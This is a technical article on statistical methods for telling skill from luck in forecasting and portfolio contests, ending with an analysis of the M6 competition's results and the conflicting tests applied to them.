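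The skilled entrant predicts a small share of the variance in returns and holds the portfolio that makes the best use of that prediction. If it predicts nothing, it holds equal amounts of all 100 assets, and this portfolio serves as the market portfolio. The results below come from 100,000 simulated contests. Dividing M6's information ratio (IR) by 15 gives a rough annual Sharpe ratio.

| Entrant | Expected IR | Approximate Sharpe ratio | Chance of first place | Chance of top 10 | Chance of top 20 |
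|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.96 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.061 | 0.123 |
| Foresees nothing (market portfolio) | 6.37 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.079 |
| Foresees 0.01% of variance | 8.98 | 0.6 | 0.004 | 0.073 | 0.170 |
| Foresees 0.03% of variance | 11.76 | 0.8 | 0.015 | 0.146 | 0.269 |
| Foresees 0.1% of variance | 18.29 | 1.2 | 0.068 | 0.317 | 0.464 |

An entrant whose expected IR is almost double the market's has only a 14.6% chance of finishing in the top 10 and a 1.5% chance of finishing first. An entrant with nearly three times the market's IR has a 6.8% chance of winning. That is about 11 times a random entrant's chance, but the winner is still one of the 162 random entrants in 93% of these contests.

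The market portfolio is less likely to win than a random one, although its expected IR is more than twice as high. Its luck is almost entirely the market's luck, which the random entrants partly share because they buy slightly more assets than they bet against. Even in a very good year for the market, the luckiest random entrant usually still finishes ahead. As in Aldous's contest, the better entrant loses because it has too little luck of its own. Staněk also designs a portfolio that exploits this by aiming for a high rank instead of a high return.

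The model may understate a skilled entrant's chances. When Staněk ran the random entrants on the actual prices from M6, their IRs for the whole contest had a standard deviation of 13.2 on average, compared with 9.4 for the real entrants, and a field with a narrower spread is easier to beat. The model also assumes that only one entrant has skill. With ten equally skilled entrants, each would win less often, but the winner would be more likely to have some skill.

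### Why correlated returns are harder than independent questions

Aldous and MacKay assume that each question provides new information. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) examines contests in which some questions do not. If 100 events come in blocks of ten that always turn out the same way, the contest effectively contains only ten events. In MacKay's example, an entrant who made the same forecast throughout each block and was 10 points off would beat a perfect rival about 38% of the time, instead of 16%.

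In another of their examples, adding events does not help. A coin toss sets a single probability, either 1/4 or 3/4, and every event in the contest then happens with that probability. Before the toss, the correct forecast for each event is 1/2. But with many events, an entrant who answers 1/2 throughout will almost certainly lose to a rival who happened to choose the probability set by the toss. A year in which the whole market rises or falls has a similar effect on a portfolio contest. An entrant who correctly judges that the direction is unpredictable will probably lose to someone who guessed it correctly.

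Markets also offer much less room for skill. In Aldous's contest, knowing the true probabilities improves the Brier score by 0.0825 compared with the benchmark. Suppose instead that each question is whether next month's stock market return will be above its long-run average, and that the best possible forecast has an R-squared of 1%, as in Campbell and Thompson's example. With normally distributed returns, the true probabilities would typically be about 0.04 away from 0.5, and knowing them would improve the score by 0.0016. By MacKay's bound, it would take about 625 months, or 52 years, for the standard deviation of the difference between the entrant's score and the benchmark's to fall to 0.0016. Even then, the benchmark would beat an entrant who knew the true probabilities about 16% of the time.

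Portfolio contests scored by the Sharpe ratio have a further source of luck. Under the Brier score, an entrant who knows nothing can avoid luck entirely by answering 0.5 every time. A portfolio entrant can't avoid it by investing less, because halving every position halves both the return and its standard deviation, leaving the ratio unchanged. M6 also ruled out holding only cash by requiring entrants to invest at least a quarter of their capital. Luck therefore affects an unskilled entrant's score about as much as a skilled one's.

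## Statistical tests for a field of many entrants

Statistical tests use the day-to-day variation in a contest's scores to estimate how large a lead could have come from luck. The right test depends on whether the host wants to compare two entrants, check the winner against the benchmark, count the skilled entrants or judge the whole ranking.

### Does one entrant beat another?

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for comparing two forecasters in 1995. It starts from the difference dₜ between the two entrants' error scores on day t. The null hypothesis is that this difference averages zero in the long run, and the statistic is

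DM = d̄ / √(v / T), with v = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

where d̄ is the average difference over T days, γ₀ is the variance of the daily difference and γₖ is its covariance with the difference k days earlier. Under the null hypothesis DM is roughly normal in long samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The covariances matter most when forecasts overlap. If entrants forecast 20-day returns every day for a year, successive forecasts share 19 of their 20 days, and the year contains only about 12 separate periods. A host who left out the covariances could understate the standard error by a factor of about √20, or 4.5.

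The test assumes that the scores are stationary, meaning their statistical behavior does not change over time. It also assumes that the host picked the two entrants before seeing the results. In a zero-skill field of 100, the winner typically finishes about 3.5 standard errors ahead of the last-place entrant, so comparing those two would almost always give a "significant" result.

A Sharpe ratio is not an average of daily scores, so it needs its own test. An older one by Jobson and Korkie assumes normal returns that are independent over time. Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, avoid both assumptions with a block bootstrap, which builds new samples by drawing blocks of consecutive days from the observed data. Their null hypothesis is that the two true ratios are equal. The steps are:

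1. Compute the difference D between the measured ratios, and its standard error s.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as long as the original. Both entrants' returns for a given day stay together.
3. Compute the difference D* and its standard error s* in the new sample, and record |D* − D| / s*.
4. Repeat thousands of times and find the value c that 5% of the recorded numbers exceed. If the interval D ± c × s does not contain zero, reject the null hypothesis.

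Keeping the two entrants' returns together preserves the correlation between them, and keeping neighboring days together preserves volatility clustering. The host must choose how many days to put in each block. Ledoit and Wolf fit a model to the returns, simulate data from it and pick the block length whose 95% intervals contain the true value closest to 95% of the time.

The main weakness is low power. If two entrants' true annualized ratios differ by 1 and their returns have a correlation of 0.41, as in M6, a two-sided 5% test would detect the difference in only about 15% of one-year contests.

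### Checking the scores every day

People who follow a contest usually compare entrants before it ends. If someone runs an ordinary 5% significance test on two equally skilled entrants after every trading day for a year, at least one test will be significant in more than 40% of contests.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) presents tests that remain valid when the results are checked every day. Each test can be understood as a bet against the null hypothesis that entrant A is no better than entrant B on average. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each outcome, bets that A will get the better score. The method limits the bets so that, if the null hypothesis is true, the gambler expects to have no more than $1 whenever the betting stops, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. A host can therefore check the total every day and reject the null hypothesis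 if it reaches $20.

The same theory gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with one for each day. There is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average difference up to its day. Choe and Ramdas compared baseball forecasts by the website FiveThirtyEight with probabilities from Las Vegas betting odds over 25,165 games. The Las Vegas odds were more accurate on average, but the confidence sequence took about 10,000 games to show this clearly.

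Choe and Ramdas's main method doesn't assume stationarity, but it requires scores that lie within fixed limits, such as the Brier score and the ranked probability score. For unbounded scores such as portfolio returns, they offer an approximate version. Valid daily checking also requires more data. For normal data, a standard confidence sequence is at least 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary confidence interval, so reaching the same precision takes more than twice as many observations.

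### Does the best entrant beat the benchmark?

Testing the winner as if the host had chosen it in advance ignores the fact that it was picked for having the best result in the whole field. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a test that accounts for this selection. The null hypothesis is that no entrant is better than the benchmark, and the test statistic is the largest average lead that any entrant has over the benchmark. Because the entrants' averages are correlated, the distribution of the largest one has no convenient formula, so White uses a bootstrap to estimate how large the lead would be by luck alone.

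In a toy contest, five entrants compete for 20 trading days. The table gives each entrant's return minus the benchmark's, in percentage points, added up by week.

| Entrant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | +2 | 0 | +4 |
| B | +3 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −2 | +3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −4 | −3 | −5 | 0 | −12 |
| E | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

A wins with a total of +4. To see what luck alone could produce, we first subtract each entrant's weekly average from its weekly results, which makes every entrant exactly as good as the benchmark. A's weeks become +2, −2, +1 and −1, and D's become −1, 0, −2 and +3. The other three entrants already average zero.

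The next step is to draw four weeks, each a block of five days, at random with replacement, using the same weeks for everyone. If the draw is weeks 2, 4, 2 and 1, A's new total is −2 − 1 − 2 + 2 = −3. The other totals are −2 for B, +4 for C, +2 for D and −2 for E. C has the best total, so in this sample an entrant with no skill has matched A's winning total of +4.

A real test would repeat this thousands of times. Here there are only 4⁴ = 256 possible draws, and it is possible to list them all. The best total is at least 4 in 140 of them, so the p-value is 55%. Other ways of handling the same data give different answers:

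| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Test A alone and ignore the search | 14% |
| Multiply that by five (Bonferroni) | 70% |
| Draw weeks separately for each entrant | 61% |
| Draw the same weeks for everyone (Reality Check) | 55% |
| The same, but leave D at its own poor average | 40% |

A, B and E tend to have good and bad weeks together, so at least one of them doing well by luck is less likely than if their results were independent. Drawing the same weeks for every entrant preserves this correlation, while drawing weeks separately for each entrant removes it and overstates how well the best entrant could do by luck. A real test needs far more than four blocks, and White's version uses blocks of random length.

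The last row shows a weakness of the Reality Check. A few losing entries with highly variable results can hide a skilled winner. D lost 12 points and is very unlikely to be as good as the benchmark. But the test subtracts D's average, which treats D as if it were that good, and D's comparatively good fourth week then produces 37 of the 140 lucky draws on its own.

The economist Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem. It leaves an entrant at its own average if that average is far enough below the benchmark. For a year of daily data, the threshold is about 1.8 standard errors. The test also divides each entrant's lead over the benchmark by its standard error, so that the most volatile entrants do not dominate. It still assesses only whether the best entrant beats the benchmark, and does not identify other skilled entrants.

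### The deflated Sharpe ratio

White's and Hansen's tests need every entrant's daily results. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) can work with the winner's returns and the number of trials, N. It builds on a simpler measure from Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which compares one measured ratio with a chosen threshold. The DSR sets that threshold at the ratio that the best of N unskilled trials would reach on average. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a paper on trading strategies found by AI models, gives the formula as

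DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4) ]

SR₀ = √V × E[max]

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and γ₃ and γ₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns. V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials, and E[max] is Bailey and colleagues' approximation for the expected best of N zero-skill scores. By convention, a result above 0.95 counts as significant.

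The threshold rises quickly when the record is short. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) evaluated trading strategies on 139 days of data after recording 545 trials. SR₀ was 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 annualized, and no strategy came close to it. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) selected the best of 901 rules for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. That rule's DSR was 0.423. Because this is below 0.5, the rule did slightly worse than the best of 901 unskilled rules would do on average.

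The 0.95 convention is stricter than a 5% false-positive rate. In a one-year contest with 100 independent zero-skill entrants, SR₀ is 2.5 and the standard error is about 1, so the winner needs a ratio of about 4.2 to pass. The best of 100 unskilled entrants exceeds 4.2 in about one contest in 700, and a threshold of 3.3 would give a 5% rate. The higher threshold makes real skill harder to detect, since an entrant with a true ratio of 3 has about a 12% chance of exceeding 4.2, compared with nearly 40% for 3.3.

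A DSR of 0.95 also does not mean the winner has a 95% chance of being skilled. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, proposed a new standard for reporting Sharpe ratios because this and similar mistakes are common. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) notes that the DSR formula corrects for skewness and kurtosis but not for correlation between successive returns.

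López de Prado and colleagues correct the standard error of the Sharpe ratio for volatility clustering, and another recent paper, *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, corrects it for the error in estimating the model behind a portfolio. In one of the paper's comparisons with an equal-weighted stock index, the correction lowered the t-statistic (the difference in Sharpe ratios divided by its standard error) from 5.39 to 5.31 for a simple neural network and raised it from 3.65 to 3.86 for a type of linear regression. Corrections of this size would seldom change the conclusion drawn from a contest, but allowing for the selection of the best of 100 entrants often would.

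### How many entrants are skilled?

*Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* (Romano and Wolf, 2005) extends the Reality Check to identify every entrant who clearly beats the benchmark. The method tests, for each entrant, the null hypothesis that the entrant is no better than the benchmark. It limits the familywise error rate, the probability of wrongly declaring even one entrant skilled, to 5%.

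1. Divide each entrant's lead over the benchmark by its standard error, and rank the results.
2. Bootstrap the whole field as in the toy contest, and find the level that the luckiest entrant exceeds in 5% of samples.
3. Declare every entrant above that level skilled.
4. Remove those entrants and repeat with the rest. A smaller field has less chance of producing an extreme score, so the level usually falls.
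5. Stop when nobody else passes.

The later steps help only when many entrants pass the earlier ones. With 100 independent entrants, the required lead starts at about 3.3 standard errors. It falls by only about 0.03 after ten entrants pass, and by 0.2 after fifty. In a contest with few skilled entrants, the stepwise method will therefore identify hardly any more of them than the Reality Check does.

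A host may accept some mistakes to find more skilled entrants. The false discovery rate is the expected share of unskilled entrants among those declared skilled. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) applied this measure to mutual funds. It defined skill by alpha, the return a fund earns, after costs and fees, beyond what its exposure to the market and a few other common factors explains.

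Their method uses the p-value from a two-sided test of whether each fund's alpha is zero. Funds with an alpha of zero have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while skilled and unskilled funds mostly have small ones. Nearly all p-values above a cutoff λ, such as 0.6, therefore come from zero-alpha funds. If W of M funds have p-values above λ, the estimated share of zero-alpha funds is

π₀ = W / [M × (1 − λ)]

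At a significance level of 10%, luck makes 5% of zero-alpha funds look significantly good. In Barras and colleagues' illustration, 75% of funds have zero alpha, so lucky ones make up 3.75% of all funds. If 5.6% of all funds look significantly good, the remaining 1.85% are skilled, and two-thirds of the apparent successes are due to luck.

Barras and colleagues estimated that, of 2,076 American stock funds from 1975 to 2006, 75.4% had zero alpha, 24.0% had negative alpha, and 0.6% had positive alpha. The last figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Before fees and other expenses, the share with positive alpha was 9.6%, so many managers could pick stocks but charged enough to cancel the benefit. Contest entrants pay no management fees, so the 9.6% figure is the closer comparison for them.

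The method has low power. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year, and the method classified 65% of them as having zero alpha. It would probably work worse in a contest. The estimate of π₀ has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points with 2,076 independent funds, but about 9 with 163 entrants. Correlation adds further error. The parts of fund returns that the common factors did not explain had an average correlation of only 0.08, but if all entrants in a contest held nearly the same portfolio, their p-values would be nearly equal, and the estimate of π₀ would depend on whether that portfolio had been lucky.

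### Comparing the field with a zero-skill field

In a 2010 study of mutual funds, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French compared the whole distribution of results with what luck would produce. They estimated each fund's alpha and subtracted it from the fund's returns, so that the adjusted returns had an alpha of exactly zero. They then drew months at random, using the same months for every fund, and recalculated all the t-statistics. After many repetitions, they could compare, for example, the 95th percentile of the actual t-statistics with the 95th percentiles of the simulated zero-skill fields.

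In lecture notes on the study, the economist John Cochrane explains that the simulated spread comes from luck alone, so if the real spread is wider, the extra width must come from differences in skill. Shrinkage uses the same reasoning to estimate how much skill varies.

A contest host could also build a zero-skill field from random portfolios, as some of the M6 studies did, but would have to make assumptions about how an unskilled entrant would choose a portfolio. Fama and French's method keeps each entrant's actual volatility and style, and the correlations between entrants.

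These correlations strongly affect the result. Suppose 1,000 entrants each have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.3. If they were independent, the median after one year would have a standard error of about 0.04, and the field's skill would be obvious even though few entrants could pass a test individually. If every pair had a correlation of 0.41, shared luck alone would give the median a standard deviation of 0.64, and a median of 0.3 could easily be luck.

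In 2006, Kosowski and colleagues had reached a more favorable conclusion about fund managers by resampling each fund separately. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (Blake, Caulfield and colleagues, 2017) reports that luck alone would have given nine of 1,788 American funds an alpha of 10% a year over five years, and that 29 funds achieved it. However, Blake and colleagues found that resampling funds separately gives narrower confidence intervals than Fama and French's method because it does not preserve the correlation between funds.

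Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on simulated funds whose true alphas they had set. When no fund had skill, Kosowski's method, at a 5% significance level, wrongly found skill in 8.5% to 23.2% of simulations, depending on the percentile tested. Fama and French's method made few such errors but usually missed real skill. When 5% of funds had an annual alpha equal to 0.75 times the volatility of their unexplained returns, it detected skill in at most 15% of simulations, even at a 10% significance level.

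Much of the problem came from funds with short histories. A random draw of months may include only a few in which such a fund existed, which can make its t-statistic extreme. These extremes overstate the role of luck. Harvey and Liu recommend restricting the analysis to funds with enough data, such as 60 months. Contest researchers can similarly analyze late entrants and dropouts separately, although an analysis of those who stayed may then favor the successful.

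### How certain are the ranks?

The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, is a group of entrants that contains the best one with a probability of about 95%. To find it, the host runs a bootstrap test of the null hypothesis that all entrants are equally good. If the test rejects that hypothesis, the host removes the worst entrant and tests the rest again. The set consists of the entrants who remain when the test no longer rejects the hypothesis.

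Noisy scores can leave almost everyone in the set, so membership alone is not evidence of skill. *Portfolio Optimisation with Causal Networks* (2026) applied the method to closely related ways of building portfolios, with Sharpe ratios between 0.35 and 0.43, and the method could not rank them. The paper also computed deflated Sharpe ratios that allowed for 146 trials, and none reached 0.95.

Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed confidence sets for individual ranks, and Morgen and Wilhelm (2024) released them as free software in *csranks*. The method compares one entrant with every other, using intervals wide enough that all the comparisons hold at once with 95% probability. If *a* entrants in a field of *N* are significantly better and *b* are significantly worse, the confidence set for the entrant's true rank runs from *a* + 1 to *N* − *b*.

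If 100 entrants have no skill and their one-year scores are independent, two Sharpe ratios must differ by about 4.9 to be significantly different in this sense. The winner typically scores about 2.5 above the average, so perhaps only the last-placed entrant is significantly worse. The winner's true rank could then be anywhere from 1st to 99th. This wide range is correct because the entrants are equally skilled.

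### How good is the winner?

A simple interval for the winner's true Sharpe ratio uses a margin wide enough for all 100 entrants' intervals to cover their true ratios at once. For a one-year score of 2.5, it runs from about −1.0 to 6.0. The interval is valid, but it is wide because it does not use the winner's lead over the other entrants.

Conditional methods do use the lead. They ask how likely a score of 2.5 would be, given that this entrant finished first and that the runner-up scored what it did. Pav describes an estimate of this kind, the true ratio at which the winner would have had an even chance of scoring above or below its actual result. For independent one-year scores and a winning ratio of 2.5, the estimates are:

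| Runner-up's score | Estimated true ratio of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1.50 | 2.2 |
| 2.30 | −0.8 |
| 2.45 | −11.3 |

The last estimate is implausible because, when two scores are almost equal, tiny differences between them change the result greatly. Pav found that such estimates had much larger errors than the alternatives. This is a serious weakness because close finishes are common in large contests.

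In "Inference on Winners", Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey proposed a hybrid method that combines the conditional calculation with a wide interval covering all entrants at once, to keep the estimate within a plausible range. The result stays close to the ordinary interval for a single entrant when the winner is far ahead, and it allows for more luck when the finish is close, without producing estimates like −11.3.

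### Why a failed test does not show that nobody has skill

When power is low, a failed test changes the odds very little. Suppose a host thinks there is a 50% chance that a field contains skilled entrants. The host then runs a test that detects their skill 15% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the field contains skill falls only to

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 49%

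The host has learned almost nothing. With 80% power, the same result would have lowered the chance to 18%.

An entrant with a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 after one year has a 95% confidence interval from about −1.7 to 2.3, which includes both hopeless and outstanding ratios. A host can conclude that an entrant has little skill only if the interval lies entirely below the smallest ratio that matters. If that ratio is 0.5 and the measured ratio is zero, this takes about 15 years of results with a two-sided 95% interval.

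### Hidden trials

A contest can have many more trials than entrants. Suppose each of 100 entrants tries 50 models on the year of data that determines the score and submits only the best. The winner is the best of up to 5,000 models. If no model has skill and their results are independent, the expected best Sharpe ratio is 3.7, compared with 2.5 for 100 models. Similar models count as fewer independent trials, so *Equity Strategy Backtesting* uses an estimate of the effective number of independent trials.

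The extra trials inflate a contest score only if entrants can learn something about the data used to compute it. In a live evaluation, an entrant may reject a thousand models before submitting one, but none of them could have been fitted to the coming months. The search can make the entrant's own backtest look far too good, but it doesn't inflate the contest score. With a fixed holdout, entrants can learn about the data by submitting repeatedly or by finding the historical prices from which the host built the holdout.

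A host usually cannot reconstruct such a search. White points out that correcting for other people's data snooping requires the performance record of every model they tried, and entrants seldom keep or publish these records. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, every strategy the AI agents propose must go through one evaluation program, which records it automatically.

A rough count of trials is often good enough, because the expected best score grows slowly with the number of trials. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, further exploration raised the count from 545 to 1,620, which by the same formula raises the 139-day threshold only from 0.26 to about 0.29 per day. Treating a search through 500 models as a single trial is a much larger error, because it sets the threshold at zero.

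## Tests on a completed contest: the M6 competition of 2022–2023

Researchers have a year of forecasts and portfolio weights from every M6 entrant, along with the public prices of every asset. They have used these records to test whether the best entrants had skill, and have reached conflicting conclusions about the investment track.

### Rules and results

M6 covered 50 stocks from the S&P 500 and 50 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like shares but usually hold many stocks, bonds or other assets. It ran for twelve four-week rounds, from March 2022 to February 2023. Before each round, entrants submitted forecasts for one track and a portfolio for another. The forecasting track used the ranked probability score (RPS), with equal probabilities as the benchmark. The investment track used the information ratio (IR), and its benchmark held equal amounts of all 100 assets. Entrants could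 bet against assets, and uninvested capital earned nothing.

Of the 226 entrants, 163 joined in time for the first round and so had a score for the full year. If an entrant missed a deadline, its previous submission carried over. Makridakis and colleagues report that 39 of the 163 submitted only once, at the start, and that 26 made a new submission for every round.

In *Never Have I Ever ... Won M6 competition?*, Mashlakov describes finishing second from bottom in the third round, missing the next deadline by a few minutes, and then finishing first in the fourth round with the same portfolio. Mashlakov was mostly betting against assets at the time, and the benchmark gained 1.8% in the third round and lost 6.3% in the fourth.

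Over the full year, 38 entrants (23%) beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 (29%) beat the investment benchmark, and 11 beat both, about as many as would be expected if success in the two tracks were unrelated (38 × 47 / 163 ≈ 11). Among the 138 entrants who submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04. But noise would have made any but a strong link hard to detect. If skill accounts for 8% of the variance in investment scores, as in the earlier example of a one-year contest, even a perfect correlation between the two kinds of skill would produce a correlation of at most 0.28 between the scores.

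Makridakis and colleagues concluded that market efficiency, the hypothesis that prices already reflect all available information, held for most entrants but not for the best ones. A few entrants earned about 30% in a year when the benchmark earned 0.5%. They also noted that entrants' information ratios (IRs) had a mean of −3.4 and a standard deviation of 9.8, so about 16% of entrants should have exceeded 6.4, well above the benchmark's 0.45. But 6.4 is one standard deviation above the mean, and about 16% of any normal distribution lies above that point, whether or not anyone has skill. An IR of 6.4 corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of only about 0.4. Over M6's 238 trading days, luck alone gives an entrant's IR a standard error of √238, or about 15.4.

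The organizers wrote that they could neither accept nor reject market efficiency on one year of data, and that separating skill from luck would take much longer. For the ten best portfolios, neither the entrants' own forecasts nor the forecasts implied by their portfolio weights explained the returns well, and the organizers thought that luck may have played a part.

The round-by-round results also look much like chance. One entrant had a higher IR than the investment benchmark in eleven of the twelve rounds, three did in nine, and none did in all twelve. In an average round, 45% of the 148 entrants with portfolios of their own beat the benchmark. If each had an independent 45% chance in every round, about five would be expected to beat it in nine or more rounds, compared with the actual four. The chance of at least one entrant beating it in eleven or more would be about 14%.

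### Staněk's test of equal Sharpe ratios

Staněk tested the null hypothesis that all entrants had the same expected Sharpe ratio, using a method that Wright, Yam and Yung published in 2014. The test statistic is

T² = n × d′V⁻¹d

where n is the number of days, d lists the difference between each entrant's Sharpe ratio and the next entrant's, and V describes how those differences vary together. Multiplying by V⁻¹ gives more weight to the differences that the data measure precisely. With few entrants and a long record, T² follows a chi-squared distribution if the null hypothesis is true.

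Wright, Yam and Yung had demonstrated the test on 18 portfolios over eight years, but M6 had 163 entrants and a record of only 238 days. With that many entrants, V contains more than 13,000 separate variances and covariances, all of which the test must estimate from those 238 days. Some combinations of entrants then look far less variable than they are, and V⁻¹ gives those combinations very large weight.

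Staněk checked the test on simulated contests in which every entrant had the same expected Sharpe ratio. At the 5% level, a correct test would reject the null hypothesis in 5% of them.

| Entrants | False rejections, standard test | False rejections, bootstrap test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 89.8% | 7.5% |
| 163 | 100% | 5.5% |

The bootstrap version replaces the chi-squared distribution with one built from the submitted portfolios. For each entrant in each round, a coin toss determines whether to keep the portfolio or reverse it by swapping the assets bought with those bet against. This makes everyone's expected Sharpe ratio zero. Repeating the procedure 1,000 times gives the range of T² that chance produces.

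For the actual M6 entries, the bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.926, far too high to reject equality. In the published version of the paper (2025), Staněk says this supports the view that any apparent outperformance is "indistinguishable from statistical noise".

However, the test could easily have missed real skill. Staněk reports its rate of false alarms but not its power, and a rough calculation suggests the power was low. Suppose M6 had 150 distinct entrants whose returns all had a correlation of 0.41 with one another, and one entrant's true Sharpe ratio was 2 higher than everyone else's. Even if V were known exactly, the test would reject equality in only about 11% of one-year contests. If instead ten entrants each had a true ratio 1 higher than the rest, it would reject equality in about 23%. The test looks for differences anywhere in the field, so random variation among the ordinary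 entrants makes a few good ones hard to detect.

Staněk acknowledges that some entrants may be able to beat the benchmark consistently. He had no obvious reason to play down the winners' skill, since, according to the University of Nicosia, he won the $32,000 first prize for the two tracks combined.

### Schneider and colleagues' test of alphas

Schneider and colleagues estimated each entrant's alpha, the return that its exposure to well-known market indices does not explain. They fitted this equation to the entrant's daily returns:

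r − r₀ = α + Σ βⱼ(fⱼ − r₀) + ε

Here α is alpha, r the entrant's return, r₀ the risk-free rate, fⱼ the return on index j, βⱼ the entrant's exposure to that index and ε the noise. One version of the model used only the S&P 500, and the other used seven indices: the S&P 500, the Nasdaq-100, a cryptocurrency index and four indices of hedge-fund strategies.

Adjusting for exposure is useful because the S&P 500 lost 4.4% during the contest. About 69% of entrants did better than that, but an entrant could do so just by holding less stock.

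| | Seven indices | S&P 500 only | Expected if every alpha were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly positive alphas | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Significantly negative alphas | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Largest alpha, annualized | 30.8% | 30.0% | – |

In both versions, only one alpha was significantly positive, fewer than luck would produce on average. Its p-value in the S&P 500 version was 0.041, or 0.0501 after correcting for correlation between successive days. The Bonferroni correction for 163 entrants would require a p-value below 0.0003. The excess of negative alphas appeared only in the version with seven indices, so it depends on the choice of comparison.

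A shortage of positive alphas is weak evidence against skill, because a year of data gives only an imprecise estimate of alpha. If the part of an entrant's return that the indices do not explain has a volatility of 10% a year, the standard error of the estimated alpha is also about 10%. The estimate must then be about 20% to be statistically significant, and an entrant with a true alpha of 5% would reach that level only about 7% of the time.

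Schneider and colleagues then used the Gibbons-Ross-Shanken test to assess the joint null hypothesis that all 163 alphas were zero. They rejected it in both versions of the model, with p-values below 0.0001.

### Why the two joint tests disagree

The tests have different null hypotheses, and either can be true when the other is false. If one entrant holds the whole market and another makes random bets that cancel out its market exposure, both have an alpha of zero, but their expected Sharpe ratios differ. If every entrant picks equally bad stocks, their Sharpe ratios can all be equal while their alphas are all negative.

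Rejecting the hypothesis of zero alphas also does not show that the leading entrants were skilled, because the test counts negative alphas as much as positive ones. In the seven-index model, 11 of the 12 significant alphas were negative. A reliably negative alpha would still be interesting, because M6 charged no trading costs and anyone could have profited by reversing the portfolio.

There is also reason to doubt the joint rejection itself. Fifteen of the portfolios had the same daily returns as the equal-weighted benchmark. Like Staněk's test, the joint test has to invert a covariance matrix, and the matrix has no inverse if two portfolios have identical returns. Staněk therefore counted the identical portfolios as a single entrant, but Schneider and colleagues do not say how they handled them. If rounding differences let the software invert the matrix anyway, the result could be meaningless.

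The test statistic was also implausibly large, at 15.3 in the S&P 500 version. The joint test in effect finds the combination of entrants' portfolios that had the best Sharpe ratio in hindsight, after removing exposure to the index. With 163 portfolios and 238 days, a statistic of 15.3 implies that this combination had an annualized ratio of about 90. Choosing the best combination in hindsight would typically give a ratio of about 24 even if no entrant had skill. To reach 90, the true ratio would have to be nearly 50, far higher than that of any real investment fund.

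The treatment of cash is one possible explanation. M6 paid no interest on uninvested capital, but the factor model subtracts the risk-free rate from every return. Suppose an entrant put a quarter of its capital in the benchmark and left the rest in cash, at an interest rate of 3%. In the model, holding four units of this portfolio and betting against one unit of the benchmark removes all the price risk and leaves a steady loss of 9% a year. Because this loss has almost no volatility, its Sharpe ratio is enormous and negative, and the test squares it. If Schneider and colleagues used market interest rates, which rose above 4% in the United States during the contest, this effect could make the test reject zero alphas even if nobody had any ability to pick assets.

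The joint rejection is therefore poor evidence that any entrant was skilled, and Staněk's high p-value is poor evidence that none was.

### Comparisons with random portfolios

Besides the two sets described earlier, Schneider and colleagues generated 1,000 random portfolios that only bet against assets. For each portfolio in the three sets, they drew a new ten of the 100 assets every round and weighted them equally. The table shows the average final value of $100 and the average maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall from an earlier peak.

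| | Average final value of $100 | Average maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| M6 entrants | $97.60 | 15% |
| Random, buying only | $100.67 | 19.3% |
| Random, betting against assets only | $96.03 | 17.2% |
| Random, mixing both | $99.59 | 10.3% |

The average entrant did worse than two of the three kinds of random portfolio. This does not show that entrants were worse than random, because they shared many bets and the contest covered only one year of prices. Only the random portfolios that mixed the other two kinds produced Sharpe ratios high enough to win the contest.

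Staněk's random portfolios also had extreme results similar to those in the real contest. When he ran them on the actual M6 prices, the top 1% had IRs above 29.8 on average, compared with 26.2 in the contest. The bottom 1% had IRs below −29.1, compared with −26.3.

This match depends on an assumption that does not fit the entries well. Only about 54% of the random entrants' positions were purchases, whereas purchases made up about 75% of the money invested in the submitted portfolios. Chance market movements affect entrants who mostly buy more similarly, which narrows the range of their scores.

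In a rough calculation with Staněk's model, random entrants who still divided their money equally among 71 assets but bought three for each one they bet against would have IRs with a standard deviation of only about 5, compared with 9.4 for the real entrants and 13.2 for Staněk's random ones. The real scores are more spread out than luck alone would produce in this version of the model, but skill need not explain the difference. Real entrants also varied in how many assets they held and how heavily they bet against the market, and some may have chosen unusual portfolios to improve their chance of a prize, all of which would widen the range of scores without any skill. Random portfolios can show that luck could produce scores like M6's, but they can't show whether it did unless we know how unskilled entrants would have chosen.

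### The winner's deflated Sharpe ratio

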